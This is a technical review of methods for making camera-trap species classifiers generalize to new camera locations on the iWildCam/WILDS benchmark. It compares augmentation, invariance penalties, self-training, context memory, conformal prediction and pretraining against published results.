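Good outlines are harder to get. In an example from Beery and colleagues' paper on the 2021 competition data, MegaDetector drew a box around vegetation, and DeepMAC then outlined part of a plant. If a photo with such a mask is labelled "ocelot", Copy-Paste will put the piece of plant on a new background and train the classifier to call it an ocelot. Gao's team used the released masks, so their results show that the method tolerates some such errors, but a collection with many small or dark animals could have far more of them.

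Other researchers have used pasting to make the benchmark harder. *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* (2023) introduces iWildCam-N, which adds a smaller animal of a different species to each photo that contains an animal. The correct label is still the original animal's species, so both the pasted animal and the background can mislead the classifier.

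The closest thing to an independent replication is *Copy-paste augmentation improves automatic species identification in camera trap images*, by Mesnage, Corbett and colleagues, which used photos from Snapshot Serengeti. They cut out 5,235 animals automatically, checked the cut-outs by hand and discarded about a third. They trained YOLOv5, a network that locates and identifies animals in one step, on 500 real photos per class, with and without 500 pasted ones. Over ten random divisions of the locations, adding the pasted photos raised mean average precision at unseen locations by 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they report as a gain of 8 ± 2%.

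Those figures imply a starting score of only about 0.2, so the absolute gain is small. More importantly, the backgrounds came from the test locations, and the team also used ten photos per class from those locations to monitor training. The experiment therefore shows that pasting can prepare a model for new sites when photos from those sites are already available, which is an easier task than the one in WILDS. It does not confirm that backgrounds from the training locations help at new ones.

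The Serengeti results also varied by species. Eight classes did substantially worse with pasted photos, including civet, striped hyena, hippopotamus and elephant. All but the elephant are at least partly active at night, and Mesnage and colleagues suspect that the program pasted animals lit by a flash onto daytime scenes. Aardvark and porcupine are nocturnal too, yet they improved, so the lighting mismatch can't be the full explanation. Pasting helped with one or two real photos per class but hurt with four or eight, so it may not reliably help the rarest species. Mesnage's team suggests pasting animals onto backgrounds from the same time of day. On WILDS, researchers could add that condition to Same Y by using the photos' timestamps.

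## Training for consistency across cameras

Copy-Paste weakens the link between a species and a background by changing the training photos. Other methods leave the photos unchanged and use each photo's camera ID, which ERM ignores. The reasoning is that whatever works at every training camera should also work at a new one. Most of these methods come from general machine-learning research, and Koh and colleagues tested three of them on iWildCam in 2021.

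### What the methods optimise

Write R_d for the average loss on the photos from camera d, with D training cameras in all. A version of ERM that counts every camera equally minimises

(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_D) / D

CORAL and IRM, as Koh's team ran them, add a penalty to this average. A number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

*CORAL* (correlation alignment) works on the features, the numbers that the network calculates from a photo just before it scores the species. Each camera has a mean feature vector m_d and a covariance matrix C_d, which records how the features vary together. The penalty is

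λ · average over pairs of cameras a, b of ( ‖m_a − m_b‖² + ‖C_a − C_b‖² )

where ‖ ‖² adds up the squared differences between entries. The penalty is zero when the features have the same means and covariances at every camera.

*IRM* (invariant risk minimization) allows the features to differ between cameras but requires one final classifier w to be the best possible at all of them:

minimise R₁ + … + R_D, subject to: w minimises R_d at every camera d

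Solving this exactly is too expensive, so the usual version multiplies all the species scores by a number s, sets s to 1 and adds the penalty

λ · [ (∂R₁/∂s)² + … + (∂R_D/∂s)² ]

If mud predicts impala at camera A but not at camera B, a network that relies on mud could reduce its loss by scaling its scores up at A and down at B. The derivative of the loss with respect to that scale is therefore nonzero at both cameras, so the penalty discourages the network from using mud.

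*Group DRO* (distributionally robust optimization) replaces the average with the worst case:

minimise the largest of R₁, …, R_D

The program keeps a weight for each camera and multiplies it by exp(η·R_d) during training, where R_d is that camera's loss, so the weight shifts towards cameras with a high loss. Koh's team used the default η of 0.01.

*Fish* compares gradients. The gradient G_d is the direction in which a change to the network's weights would raise the loss at camera d fastest. If the inner product G_a · G_b is positive, a small step that lowers the loss at camera a also lowers it at camera b. Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, therefore minimise

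ERM loss − γ · average over pairs of cameras a, b of (G_a · G_b)

Optimising this directly requires second derivatives, which are expensive for a large network. Fish approximates it:

1. Copy the network.
2. Train the copy for one small step on photos from one camera, then for one step on photos from another, and so on.
3. Move the original network part of the way towards the copy.

With two cameras and a step size α, the second step uses a gradient that the first step has already altered. Averaged over both orders, the copy's movement is approximately

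−α(G_a + G_b) + (α²/2) · ∇(G_a · G_b)

The first term is ordinary training, and the second pushes the inner product up, although the program never calculates it.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small artificial dataset in which one feature is stable and the others change meaning between domains. ERM reached 97% accuracy in training and 57% on a new domain, while gradient matching reached 93% on both.

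*Adversarial training* uses a second network that tries to guess the camera from the features. The classifier's training makes the species easy to recognise and the camera hard to guess:

minimise species loss − λ · camera-guessing loss

This is the remedy that Beery and colleagues tried without success on their Caltech cameras in 2018. They give no figures.

### The 2021 scores

Koh's team used the same pretrained ResNet-50 for every method. They chose the learning rate and weight decay for ERM and reused them for the other methods. For CORAL they then tried penalty strengths of 0.1, 1 and 10, and for IRM 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The table gives means over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets:

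| Method | Macro F1, old cameras | Macro F1, new cameras (validation) | Macro F1, new cameras (test) | Accuracy, new cameras (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.0 (1.4) | 37.4 (1.7) | 31.0 (1.3) | 71.6% (2.5) |
| CORAL | 43.5 (3.5) | 37.0 (1.2) | 32.8 (0.1) | 73.3% (4.3) |
| Group DRO | 37.5 (1.7) | 26.3 (0.2) | 23.9 (2.1) | 72.7% (2.0) |
| IRM | 22.4 (7.7) | 20.2 (7.6) | 15.1 (4.9) | 59.8% (3.7) |

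CORAL's 1.8-point lead over plain training (ERM) at the test cameras is probably noise, since with three runs per method a lead would need to be roughly 3 points to be distinguishable from chance. CORAL was also 0.4 points behind ERM at the 32 validation cameras, which the model hadn't seen in training either. When Gao and colleagues retuned both methods for the Copy-Paste comparison, CORAL only tied with ERM.

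Even if CORAL's gain over ERM were real, it would not show that matching features helped. CORAL's training sampled cameras with equal probability, regardless of how many photos each had taken, while ERM's did not. Separating the effect of the penalty from the effect of the sampling would require an ERM run that samples cameras the same way.

Group DRO scored 7.1 points lower than ERM in macro F1 at the test cameras, but its accuracy was no lower, which suggests that it did worse mainly on rare species. IRM scored lower than ERM on every measure, though its scores varied so much between runs that the size of the gap is uncertain. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, IRM was only 2.4 points below ERM. Much of the gap in the 2021 experiment therefore seems to come from how the team set up or tuned IRM, though IRM did not improve on ERM in either experiment.

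### Why matching cameras removes species

CORAL penalizes differences in features between cameras, even when they arise because the cameras photograph different animals. Suppose one feature is a perfect impala detector, with a value of 1 for impala and 0 for everything else. At camera A, 90% of the photos show impala, and at camera B, 10% do. The feature's mean is 0.9 at A and 0.1 at B, which adds (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64 to the penalty. Halving the feature's values would cut this to 0.16, so the penalty pushes the network to weaken a feature that identifies the species perfectly.

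In the WILDS data, half of the cameras recorded fewer than five species, so differences in species between cameras are normal. These differences also cause problems for adversarial training, which trains the network to remove information about which camera took a photo. If only one camera photographed ocelots, any feature that identifies an ocelot also identifies the camera, so removing the camera information also removes what the network needs to recognize ocelots. Irie and colleagues suggested that the narrow range of species at each camera could hurt methods that group photos by domain, but they left open whether it explains the poor scores.

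CORAL makes matters worse by estimating its penalty from very few photos. Koh's default was eight photos per camera in each training batch, which would mean comparing only two cameras at a time with the iWildCam batch size of 16. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so each covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, all estimated from eight photos that may show only one or two species. Much of the penalty in a single step therefore reflects chance or which animals happened to be in the batch.

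Better estimates would not solve everything, since perfectly matched features would also lose the habitat cues.

### When the worst camera is only the noisiest

Group DRO is useful when a high loss means that the model could do better on a group. At a camera trap, a high loss can also come from bad photos or wrong labels. Suppose that labelling whole bursts at once has left a fifth of one camera's labels wrong. Even a classifier whose predicted probabilities accounted for this error rate would have an average loss of about 0.50 there. At another camera, the loss is 0.30, and better training could cut it to 0.10. The worst-case objective depends only on the first camera's loss, which can fall below 0.50 only if the model memorises the wrong labels.

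Cameras with only a handful of photos add to the problem, because one dark or mislabelled photo can make such a camera the worst-performing one. Improving accuracy on the worst training camera also does little for a new camera unless both are hard for the same reason. Label errors are a plausible explanation for Group DRO's shortfall, but nobody has tested how much of it they cause on iWildCam.

### A possible bias in IRM's penalty

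Koh and colleagues suspect that IRM's score is due to a technical fault in how its penalty is estimated. Calculating the penalty requires the square of each camera's derivative. The usual implementation estimates this by splitting the camera's photos in a batch into two halves and multiplying the two halves' derivatives. This works if the halves are independent, but they are not when the photos are drawn without replacement from a small collection.

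Take a camera with two training photos, whose derivatives are +1 and −1. The average is 0, so the correct penalty is 0, but the estimate is (+1) · (−1) = −1. In general, for a camera with N photos whose derivatives have mean g and variance v, the expected estimate is

g² − v / (N − 1)

The estimate is too low by 1/7 of the variance for a camera with 8 photos, and by 1/193 for one with 194, the median for the dataset. The program drew cameras with few photos as often as cameras with many, so the most biased estimates came up often. A negative penalty also rewards the network for increasing v, which means making its errors on a camera's photos less consistent.

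The arithmetic shows that the bias can arise, but not that it caused the low score, and Koh's team asked for further investigation. Some indirect support comes from a smaller benchmark of 24,788 Caltech photos from only four locations. With about 6,200 photos per camera, the bias would be negligible. Each method trains on three locations and is tested on the fourth. *SAND-mask* (2021), the Fish paper, and *Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) report average accuracies on this benchmark. The last of these used the smaller ResNet-18.

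| Source | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAND-mask* | 46.1% | 47.6% | 47.6% | 43.2% |
| Shi and colleagues | 47.2% | 46.4% | 47.9% | 47.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | 38.8% | 41.4% | 38.4% | 41.5% |

IRM does not collapse on this benchmark and stays within 1.5 points of ERM in all three rows. The benchmark also has fewer species than iWildCam and uses a different metric, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the bias.

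Nearly all the other results differ between rows. Group DRO trails ERM by 2.9 points in one row and leads it by 2.7 in another, while CORAL ranges from 0.8 points behind ERM to 2.6 points ahead. In *SAND-mask*, choosing CORAL's settings on the test camera itself (the oracle method) raised its accuracy from 47.6% to 52.8%, a larger change than its lead over ERM in any row.

### Later methods

On iWildCam, Fish scored 22.0, lower than the 25.1 for the ERM model that Shi and colleagues trained themselves. They describe Fish as similar to the best method on this dataset, but their table also includes the official scores of 31.0 for ERM and 32.8 for CORAL. They report 142,202 training photos from 324 locations, which does not match the current WILDS version, so their own ERM score of 25.1 is the fairer comparison.

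Shi and colleagues blame the large number of domains, and their own artificial test partly explains why a large number could reduce Fish's benefit. In the test, each domain paired its own two colours with squares and ovals, and the model had to learn to classify by shape. On new colour pairings, Fish exceeded 90% accuracy with ten or more domains. ERM was close to guessing with up to 20 domains but reached 95% with 40 or more. With many domains, ERM's plain averaging already makes each domain's shortcut less useful. This cannot fully explain the iWildCam results, because ERM still loses a third of its macro F1 at new cameras.

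*Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022) reports that LISA reached 77.1% accuracy on the WILDS tumour data, against 70.3% for plain training (ERM), but both figures vary by more than six points between runs. In Gao and colleagues' comparison on iWildCam, LISA did no better than ERM.

Chen and colleagues avoid comparing cameras at all. They multiply each feature z_j by the weight W_jk that connects it to species k, and collect the products in a matrix R, which they call the rationale for the decision. The training adds the penalty

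α · average over photos n of ‖R_n − R̄_k‖²

where k is the photo's species and R̄_k is a running average of the matrices for that species. Two impala photos should then lead to the answer "impala" for the same reasons. Because the penalty compares photos of one species, it does not punish cameras for having different animals. It scored 30.7 on iWildCam, against 30.1 for the team's own ERM run with the same ResNet-50, a difference well within the noise. Chen and colleagues explain that a rare species has so few photos that its running average is almost the same as the photo being compared with it, which leaves the penalty with nothing to correct.

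The highest score in this group comes from changing how CORAL is optimised. Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, point out that CORAL often has a smaller gap than ERM between old and new domains but is so much worse on the old ones that it also loses on the new. Their method, SDG, reverses the priorities:

minimise the penalty, subject to: the network minimises the ordinary training loss

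At each step, the update can differ from the ERM gradient by only a limited amount, and this limit shrinks as training goes on. For each weight in the network, the program chooses between the ERM step and its reverse, favouring whichever lowers the penalty.

Sener and Koltun also combined CORAL with two older rules. AND-mask changes a weight only when the gradients from different domains agree on the direction, and SAND-mask softens this into a gradual scale. The table gives macro F1 on iWildCam, with the ERM score from the same paper beside it:

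| Method | New cameras | ERM in the same paper | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL with SDG | 34.6 (1.2) | 31.0 | +3.6 |
| CORAL with SAND-mask | 33.9 (1.4) | 31.0 | +2.9 |
| Fish with SDG | 32.9 (0.2) | 31.0 | +1.9 |
| Rationale invariance | 30.7 (1.0) | 30.1 | +0.6 |
| LISA | 29.6 | 30.2 | −0.6 |
| Fish | 22.0 | 25.1 | −3.1 |
| CORAL with AND-mask | 8.2 (0.5) | 31.0 | −22.8 |

CORAL with SDG leads ERM by 3.6 points, or about 3.5 standard errors, so the lead is unlikely to come from lucky random seeds. Unequal tuning is a more serious concern. Sener and Koltun say that every method had the same budget of 20 random settings, but their ERM and CORAL figures for iWildCam match Koh's 2021 results to the decimal, including the standard deviations, so they apparently copied them. If they did, the new method had 20 trials, while ERM had nine and CORAL had only three penalty strengths on top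 of ERM's settings. The lead over CORAL alone is 1.8 points, which is too small to be significant with three runs.

Extra computing time probably does not explain the gain. Each SDG epoch took 91 minutes, compared with 57 for ordinary CORAL, but SDG ran for fewer epochs to compensate.

In the three-camera example with tree cover and tilt, the model that used tilt had the lowest training error but failed at the riverbed, so a rule that forbids any increase in training error would keep the model relying on tilt. Sener and Koltun acknowledge that their approach does not suit data where the best fit depends on a misleading cue, and assume that the WILDS datasets are not of that kind. Large networks can fit the same photos in many ways, so a penalty may still lead to a better solution. Sener and Koltun's model also did slightly better than ERM at old cameras (48.1 against 47.0), which is consistent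 with that view but could also come from the extra tuning.

The 2026 comparisons in *Chaos Is a LADDER* and *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances* do not show whether a camera-aware method can beat a well-tuned ResNet-50.

### Were the methods tested unfairly?

In defence of the methods they tested, Koh and colleagues note that most were designed for other problems. CORAL was meant to adapt a model to a new domain using unlabelled data from that domain, and Group DRO to perform well on every group in the training data. The test cameras in WILDS do not appear in the training data, and neither method had any information about them.

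Results on another WILDS dataset, where the task is to detect toxic online comments, partly support this defence. The groups are the demographic identities mentioned in the comments, and all of them occur in training. Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%. CORAL and IRM also gained about 10 points, but Koh's team attributes those gains to showing the network more examples from the minority groups, not to the penalties.

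The defence that these methods were designed for a different problem doesn't cover IRM, Fish or SDG, which were all proposed for domain generalization. It also doesn't explain why CORAL only tied with plain training (ERM) after Gao's team had tuned each method separately. Reusing ERM's settings for other methods in 2021 may have made some of them look worse than they were, but with better tuning they have so far matched ERM more often than they have beaten it.

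Koh and colleagues were also optimistic because WILDS has many more training domains than earlier benchmarks and includes information, such as the time of each photo, that new methods could use. CORAL was designed to use unlabelled photos from the new cameras, so the more direct test of it is to supply those photos.

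## Using information from the new camera

Within days of installing a new camera, a project has unlabelled photos from it, along with the camera's location and the time of each photo. Of the methods below, two need nothing from the new site, several need its unlabelled photos, and the most demanding need people to label some of them.

### Unlabelled photos from other cameras

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 819,120 unlabelled photos to iWildCam. They come from 3,215 cameras in the same Wildlife Conservation Society collection, none of which are training cameras or among the 48 test cameras. A model can therefore use the photos to learn about camera-trap images in general, but not about the specific test locations.

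Three of the six methods that the team tried on iWildCam are forms of self-training, in which the model labels the extra photos itself and then learns from its own labels. In *pseudo-labelling*, the model's most probable class ŷ for a photo u becomes its label. If p is the probability of that class, the photo adds this to the training loss:

λ(t) · ℓ(f(A(u)), ŷ) if p ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

A(u) is a distorted copy of the photo, and τ is a confidence threshold. The team tried values of τ between 0.7 and 0.95. The weight λ(t) grows from zero to its full value over the first 40% of training, because the early labels are mostly wrong.

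*FixMatch* takes the label from a nearly unaltered copy of the photo, at most flipped left to right. It then trains the model to give the same label to a heavily distorted copy, with changed colours, rotation or a blanked-out patch.

*Noisy Student* revises its labels much less often:

1. Train a first model, the teacher, on the labelled photos until it stops improving.
2. Let the teacher label all the extra photos once, with no confidence threshold.
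3. Train a second model, the student, on both sets, using distorted photos and switching off half of its final features at random.
4. Make the student the new teacher and repeat.

Sagawa's team ran two such rounds. They also tested CORAL and adversarial training (DANN), which here made the features of labelled and unlabelled photos similar instead of comparing one camera with another. The last method, SwAV, starts before ordinary training and teaches the network to put differently cropped and recoloured copies of each unlabelled photo into the same cluster.

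All methods used the ResNet-50 from the original benchmark, with RandAugment and Cutout unless the table notes otherwise. The figures are macro F1, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Method | Old cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| ERM without RandAugment and Cutout | 46.7 (0.6) | 30.6 (1.1) |
| ERM | 47.0 (1.4) | 32.2 (1.2) |
| Noisy Student | 47.5 (0.9) | 32.1 (0.7) |
| DANN | 48.5 (2.8) | 31.9 (1.4) |
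| FixMatch | 46.3 (0.5) | 31.0 (1.3) |
| Pseudo-labelling | 47.3 (0.4) | 30.3 (0.4) |
| SwAV | 47.3 (1.4) | 29.0 (2.0) |
| CORAL | 40.5 (1.4) | 27.9 (0.4) |
| ERM with the true labels of the extra photos | 54.6 (1.5) | 44.0 (2.3) |

Without the true labels for the extra photos, no method beat ERM at new cameras. The last row shows the result with those labels, which the team had hidden. Training on them raised macro F1 at new cameras by 11.8 points and narrowed the gap from 14.8 points to 10.6. The extra photos clearly contain useful information, but training on the model's own labels did not capture it.

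That row is also some of the best evidence that labelled photos from many more cameras help classifiers at new ones. It doesn't separate the effect of more cameras from the effect of more photos, because the labelled training set grew more than sixfold and the number of cameras grew up to fourteenfold.

Self-training probably failed because the model's errors at unfamiliar cameras became its training labels. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 200 of 1,000 ocelots at the extra cameras and confidently calls the other 800 agoutis. Self-training then trains it on four ocelots labelled "agouti" for each one labelled "ocelot". A confidence threshold removes such errors only if the model is unsure of them, and the Caltech classifier mislabelled bobcats with confidences of 0.82 and 0.84. Sagawa and colleagues note that the original tests of FixMatch drew labelled and unlabelled images from the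 same source, whereas in iWildCam they come from different cameras.

The extra photos also include 108,452 (13%) that show species absent from the labelled data, so every label the model gives them is wrong. The team left these photos out of the run with true labels, so that run had cleaner data as well as correct labels.

Photos from the test cameras might have worked better, but results on other WILDS datasets are mixed. On the tumour data, where the unlabelled images came from the test hospital, Noisy Student raised accuracy from 82.0% to 86.7% and SwAV to 91.4%. On satellite images from the test period, Noisy Student raised the worst region's accuracy from 34.8% to 37.8%. But FixMatch, pseudo-labelling, CORAL and DANN all did worse than ERM on both datasets, and no method beat ERM at estimating wealth from satellite images of the test countries.

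### Place, time and taxonomy during training

A classifier given a camera's coordinates could rule out species that do not live there. Classifiers that use place and time usually take them as inputs along with the photo, so every photo must have them. In iWildCam, only 67% of the photos have coordinates, and these are accurate only to within a kilometre.

Pahuja, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Reviving the Context*, avoid this requirement by using place, time and taxonomy only in training. Their system, COSMO, stores the training data as a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. The graph links each photo to its species, the hour it was taken and, where known, its coordinates. It also links each species to the larger group it belongs to.

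A ResNet-50 turns the photo into a list of numbers h. Every species, hour and place has a list t of the same length, and every type of link has a list w. The score of a link is

h₁·w₁·t₁ + h₂·w₂·t₂ + … + h_d·w_d·t_d

Training teaches COSMO to score true links higher than false ones, one type of link at a time. To classify a new photo, COSMO uses only the image, scoring the photo's link to each species and picking the species with the highest score.

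The place links could help or hurt. They train the network to use features that reveal where a photo was taken, which adversarial training penalises. If neighbouring cameras share a habitat, the network may learn that habitat. But it can also memorise the scene at each old camera, which would strengthen the background shortcut. The taxonomy links are less risky and may help the network recognise rare cats by learning from photos of more common ones.

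Pahuja and colleagues claim that their method is competitive with the leading methods on iWildCam and on Snapshot Mountain Zebra, another camera-trap dataset, and that it learns species with few photos better. "Competitive" is a modest claim for a method that adds three kinds of information, and it is consistent with the possibility that the links partly work against one another.

### Combining the photos of a burst

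At minimum, a new camera provides the other photos in the same burst. In the 2018 Caltech study, using the most confident prediction in a burst reduced error at new locations. The 2021 competition winners improved their results by averaging a burst's predictions instead of voting.

Suppose the first two frames of a burst show only the hindquarters of an animal, and the classifier gives agouti 0.55 and ocelot 0.45 for each. The third frame shows the spots, and the classifier gives ocelot 0.95. A majority vote picks agouti, two to one. The average probability of ocelot is (0.45 + 0.45 + 0.95)/3, or 0.62, so averaging picks ocelot, which is correct. Choosing the most confident frame does too. Both rules can fail when the most confident frame is wrong.

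Multiplying the probabilities would be a mistake because it treats the frames as independent evidence. If the classifier gives ocelot a probability of 0.6 in each of three near-identical frames, the combined probability would be 0.77, although the three frames provide little more evidence than one. All of these rules also assign one species to the whole burst, so they fail when two species appear in the same frame.

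Voting across frames may not improve accuracy. In *Context R-CNN*, Beery, Wu and colleagues (2019) applied a majority vote to the confident detections in three neighbouring frames at unseen Serengeti cameras. Voting scored 37.8 mAP, against 37.9 for single photos.

### Summarising a batch of photos

A method can also use photos from different triggers, which show the same scene at other times. Bao and Karaletsos (2023), in *Contextual Vision Transformers for Robust Representation Learning*, add a summary of the camera to a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. Their ContextViT adds one more token for the camera:

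t_c = b + W · m_c

Here m_c is the average of all patch tokens from one camera's photos in the current batch, and b and W are learned in training. The network calculates a new context token before each layer. At a new camera, it calculates these tokens from unlabelled photos without changing its weights.

Bao and Karaletsos tested the token on three pretrained networks. They report accuracy at the new iWildCam cameras, not macro F1:

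| Pretrained network | Ordinary training | With context tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 75.7% | 77.7% | 2.0 |
| SWAG ViT-B/16 | 77.5% | 79.6% | 2.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 81.5% | 82.9% | 1.4 |

The gains are consistent and larger than the reported spread between runs, which is at most 0.6 points, but they are small compared with the effect of other choices. The team's ordinary training of CLIP scored 3.2 points above an earlier published result for the same network, probably because the two used different distortions and learning-rate schedules. Rare species barely affect accuracy, so the gains could come entirely from common animals and empty photos.

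The earlier example with tree cover and tilt suggests that such a summary can make a camera's habitat clearer without showing which parts of the background are reliable. Averaging ten photos from a camera cuts the noise in each reading (σ²) from 1/3 to 1/30. A model that uses only tree cover would then predict 0.95 at the riverbed instead of 0.67, close to the true value of 1. A model that uses both cues would give each a weight of 0.49 and still predict 0, because the average also gives a clearer reading of the tilt.

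ContextViT is one kind of *test-time adaptation*, which means adjusting a model to unlabelled test data while it is in use. Other kinds change the network's weights. A common choice is to lower the entropy of the predictions,

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K)

which is near zero when the network puts almost all the probability on one class. Lowering it makes the network surer of the answer it already favours. Sagawa and colleagues note that self-training amounts to the same thing in certain formulations, so the method shares the weakness described above. Camera traps add a further danger, since a batch from one camera may consist of fifty empty photos and a single agouti, and the network could drift towards answering "empty" every time.

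### A memory of up to a month

Context R-CNN uses far more photos from the camera. It extends Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes boxes and then classifies each one, and it works as follows:

1. A fixed copy of the detector processes the camera's other photos, up to a month before and after the current one.
2. For the best box or boxes in each photo, the program stores a list of features with the date, time and position in the frame. The memory holds up to 8,500 such entries.
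3. For each box in the current photo, the network compares the box's features with every entry and turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1.
4. It adds the weighted average of the entries to the box's features, then classifies the box.

In symbols, with a for the box's features and b_j for entry j, the weight of the entry is

w_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_m)), where s_j = k(a) · q(b_j) / (T√d)

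The functions k and q are learned, d is the number of features, and T controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the best matches. Suppose the camera photographs a warthog in the dark on Tuesday and took a clear photo of one on Sunday. If the two photos are similar enough, the clear one gets a high weight and helps identify the dark one.

The team trained on some cameras and tested on others. The table gives mAP for finding and naming animals at 45 unseen Serengeti cameras:

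| What the model could use besides the box itself | mAP |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.9 |
| Other boxes in the same photo | 44.9 |
| Boxes in three neighbouring frames | 46.4 |
| Memory of one minute | 50.3 |
| Memory of one hour | 52.1 |
| Memory of one day | 52.5 |
| Memory of one week | 54.1 |
| Memory of one month | 55.6 |
| Memory of one month and three neighbouring frames | 55.9 |

At 40 unseen Caltech cameras, the full system raised mAP from 56.8 to 76.3. Most of the Serengeti gain did not require a long memory. Comparing the boxes within one photo alone added 7.0 points, presumably because animals come in groups and one clear zebra helps to identify the others. A memory of one minute, which mostly covers the burst, achieved 70% of the gain from a month's memory, and the rest of the month added the remaining 5.3 points.

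The memory also holds features from empty photos. A rock that looks like an animal appears at the same spot in hundreds of them, and the network can learn to ignore it. Storing only boxes from photos with animals lowered the score from 55.6 to 53.9. Beery and colleagues examined the model's 100 most confident detections in photos labelled "empty" and found that 97 showed animals the annotators had missed. The other three were the same tree, which the model had labelled "giraffe". An early mistake can spread like this because the network uses it, through the memory, as evidence for the next photo.

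The scores cover only new cameras, so they don't show whether the memory narrows the gap between old and new cameras or helps equally at both. They also come from the cameras set aside for validation, so picking the best-scoring version may have inflated its score slightly, though hardly by 18 points. The window includes photos taken after the one being classified as well as before it. A project that sorts its photos at the end of a season can use all of them, but a system that sends alerts can use only the earlier ones, and on the first night it has almost none.

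### Correcting the uncertainty without labels

Unlabelled photos can also help a project judge how far to trust a classifier without changing its predictions. *Conformal prediction* replaces a single label with a list of candidate species that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The project takes labelled photos that the model has not trained on and calculates 1 − p for each, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct species. It then finds the value that 90% of these scores are at or below. If that value is 0.95, the list for each later photo includes every species with a probability of at least 5%.

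The 90% rate holds only if the later photos resemble the labelled ones. At a new camera the correct species falls below the 5% line more often, so the lists miss it too often. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) corrects for this by giving some labelled photos more weight than others when calculating the threshold. The correct species in the unlabelled photos is unknown, but the score of every possible species is known. The method therefore calculates two distributions of scores, one assuming that the model's probabilities are exactly right and the other assuming that the correct species is random. The true distribution usually lies between them, so the method chooses weights that bring the labelled photos' scores close to both.

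They used 300 labelled photos and 300 unlabelled ones from the test data. On iWildCam, with a target of 90%, the results without any extra change in the species mix were:

| Method | Lists that contain the right species | Average length of the list |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79.6% | 24.4 |
| Weights from an estimated likelihood ratio | 80.3% | 25.8 |
| Correia and Louizos | 88.2% | 46.2 |
| Scaling by the model's entropy | 95.2% | 79.7 |
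| Best achievable threshold | 90.0% | 51.6 |

The correction recovered most of the lost coverage and still gave meaningful gains with as few as 30 photos from each side. When the species mix was also changed artificially, coverage stayed at 88.2%, compared with 82.5% without correction.

But a list of 46 species is useless as an identification. Even the best threshold requires almost 52, because the method keeps the model's ranking of the species and changes only where the list is cut off. Long lists at a new camera are useful as a warning that the classifier cannot yet narrow down the species there and that people should review its labels.

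### A few labels from the new camera

Unlike unlabelled photos, labelled photos from the new camera show which of the classifier's answers are wrong. A modest number of labels is enough for a useful check of its accuracy. If people label one photo from each of 100 randomly chosen bursts and the classifier gets 80 right, its accuracy is 80%, give or take about 8 points. The check is of little use for rare species, since a species that appears in 0.5% of bursts has a 61% chance of being absent from the sample.

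The same labels can correct the species mix the classifier learned in training. In the earlier example, a blurred photo fits an ocelot three times as well as an agouti, but the classifier labels it "agouti" because only 10% of its training animals were ocelots. Suppose people identify the animals in 40 separate bursts at the new camera and half are ocelots. The true share is then probably between 35% and 65%, which gives the blurred animal a 62% to 85% chance of being an ocelot. So 40 labels are enough to fix this error without retraining.

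Retraining the classifier on local photos, or on-site fine-tuning, needs more data from the new camera. Retraining only the last layer of a ResNet-50 for ten species still means fitting 20,480 weights, and the labelled photos may come from a few dozen encounters. In streaming tests by Jeon and colleagues, ordinary training on each camera's past labels made BioCLIP 2 much less accurate on later photos. Accuracy improved when they updated only a small part of the network and used a loss function designed for imbalanced classes. A project with few labels should therefore keep most of the network fixed and compare the retrained model with the original on later photos before switching.

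Labels from the place where a classifier will be used can improve it far more than labels from elsewhere. On the WILDS tumour data, labelling one slide from the test hospital, about 8,500 image patches, raised accuracy by 11.9 points. On iWildCam, it took 710,668 labelled photos from other cameras to raise macro F1 by 11.8 points. The tasks and metrics differ too much for a direct comparison, and a single camera may not record the species that matter at the next one. Still, the contrast suggests that a project should start labelling at the sites it wants to monitor.

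*Active learning* aims to reduce the number of labels a classifier needs. A program selects the unlabelled photos likely to improve the classifier most, such as those with the least confident predictions. People label these photos, the classifier trains on them, and the process repeats. *A deep active learning system for species identification and counting* reported in 2019 that 14,100 labels were enough to match the best earlier accuracy on a collection of 3.2 million photos, which is under half a percent of the collection. The program could choose photos from the whole collection, so this figure can guide planning for a new project but doesn't show how many labels one added camera needs.

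Selected photos are also a biased sample. If the program picks only difficult photos for labeling, the classifier's accuracy on them will be lower than on all the camera's photos, and their species mix will differ from the camera's overall mix. A project that uses active learning therefore still needs a separate set of randomly chosen bursts to check its classifier.

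## Larger pretrained models and the WILDS leaderboard

Most of the methods described so far started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and changed the photos, the objective or the information available at the new camera. The highest published scores on iWildCam came from starting with a different network. The top entries on the WILDS leaderboard, the public ranking of results on the benchmark, start from CLIP, which was pretrained on images and captions from the web, and *fine-tune* it by continuing its training on the camera-trap photos.

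### Why broad pretraining can help

ERM relies most on the features that respond most strongly when training begins. Suppose every impala photo activates a horn feature and a mud feature, and that training adjusts only the last layer, starting from zero. Each weight then grows in proportion to the value of its feature, so a feature's contribution to the impala score is proportional to the square of that value:

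| Pretraining | Horn feature | Mud feature | Share of the impala score from mud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.5 | 1 | 80% |
| Broad | 2 | 1 | 20% |

At a new camera with no mud, the first classifier loses four-fifths of its evidence for impala and the second loses one-fifth. Broad pretraining could produce the second classifier's stronger horn feature because photos captioned "impala" come from zoos, roadsides and savannas, so no single background appears in all of them.

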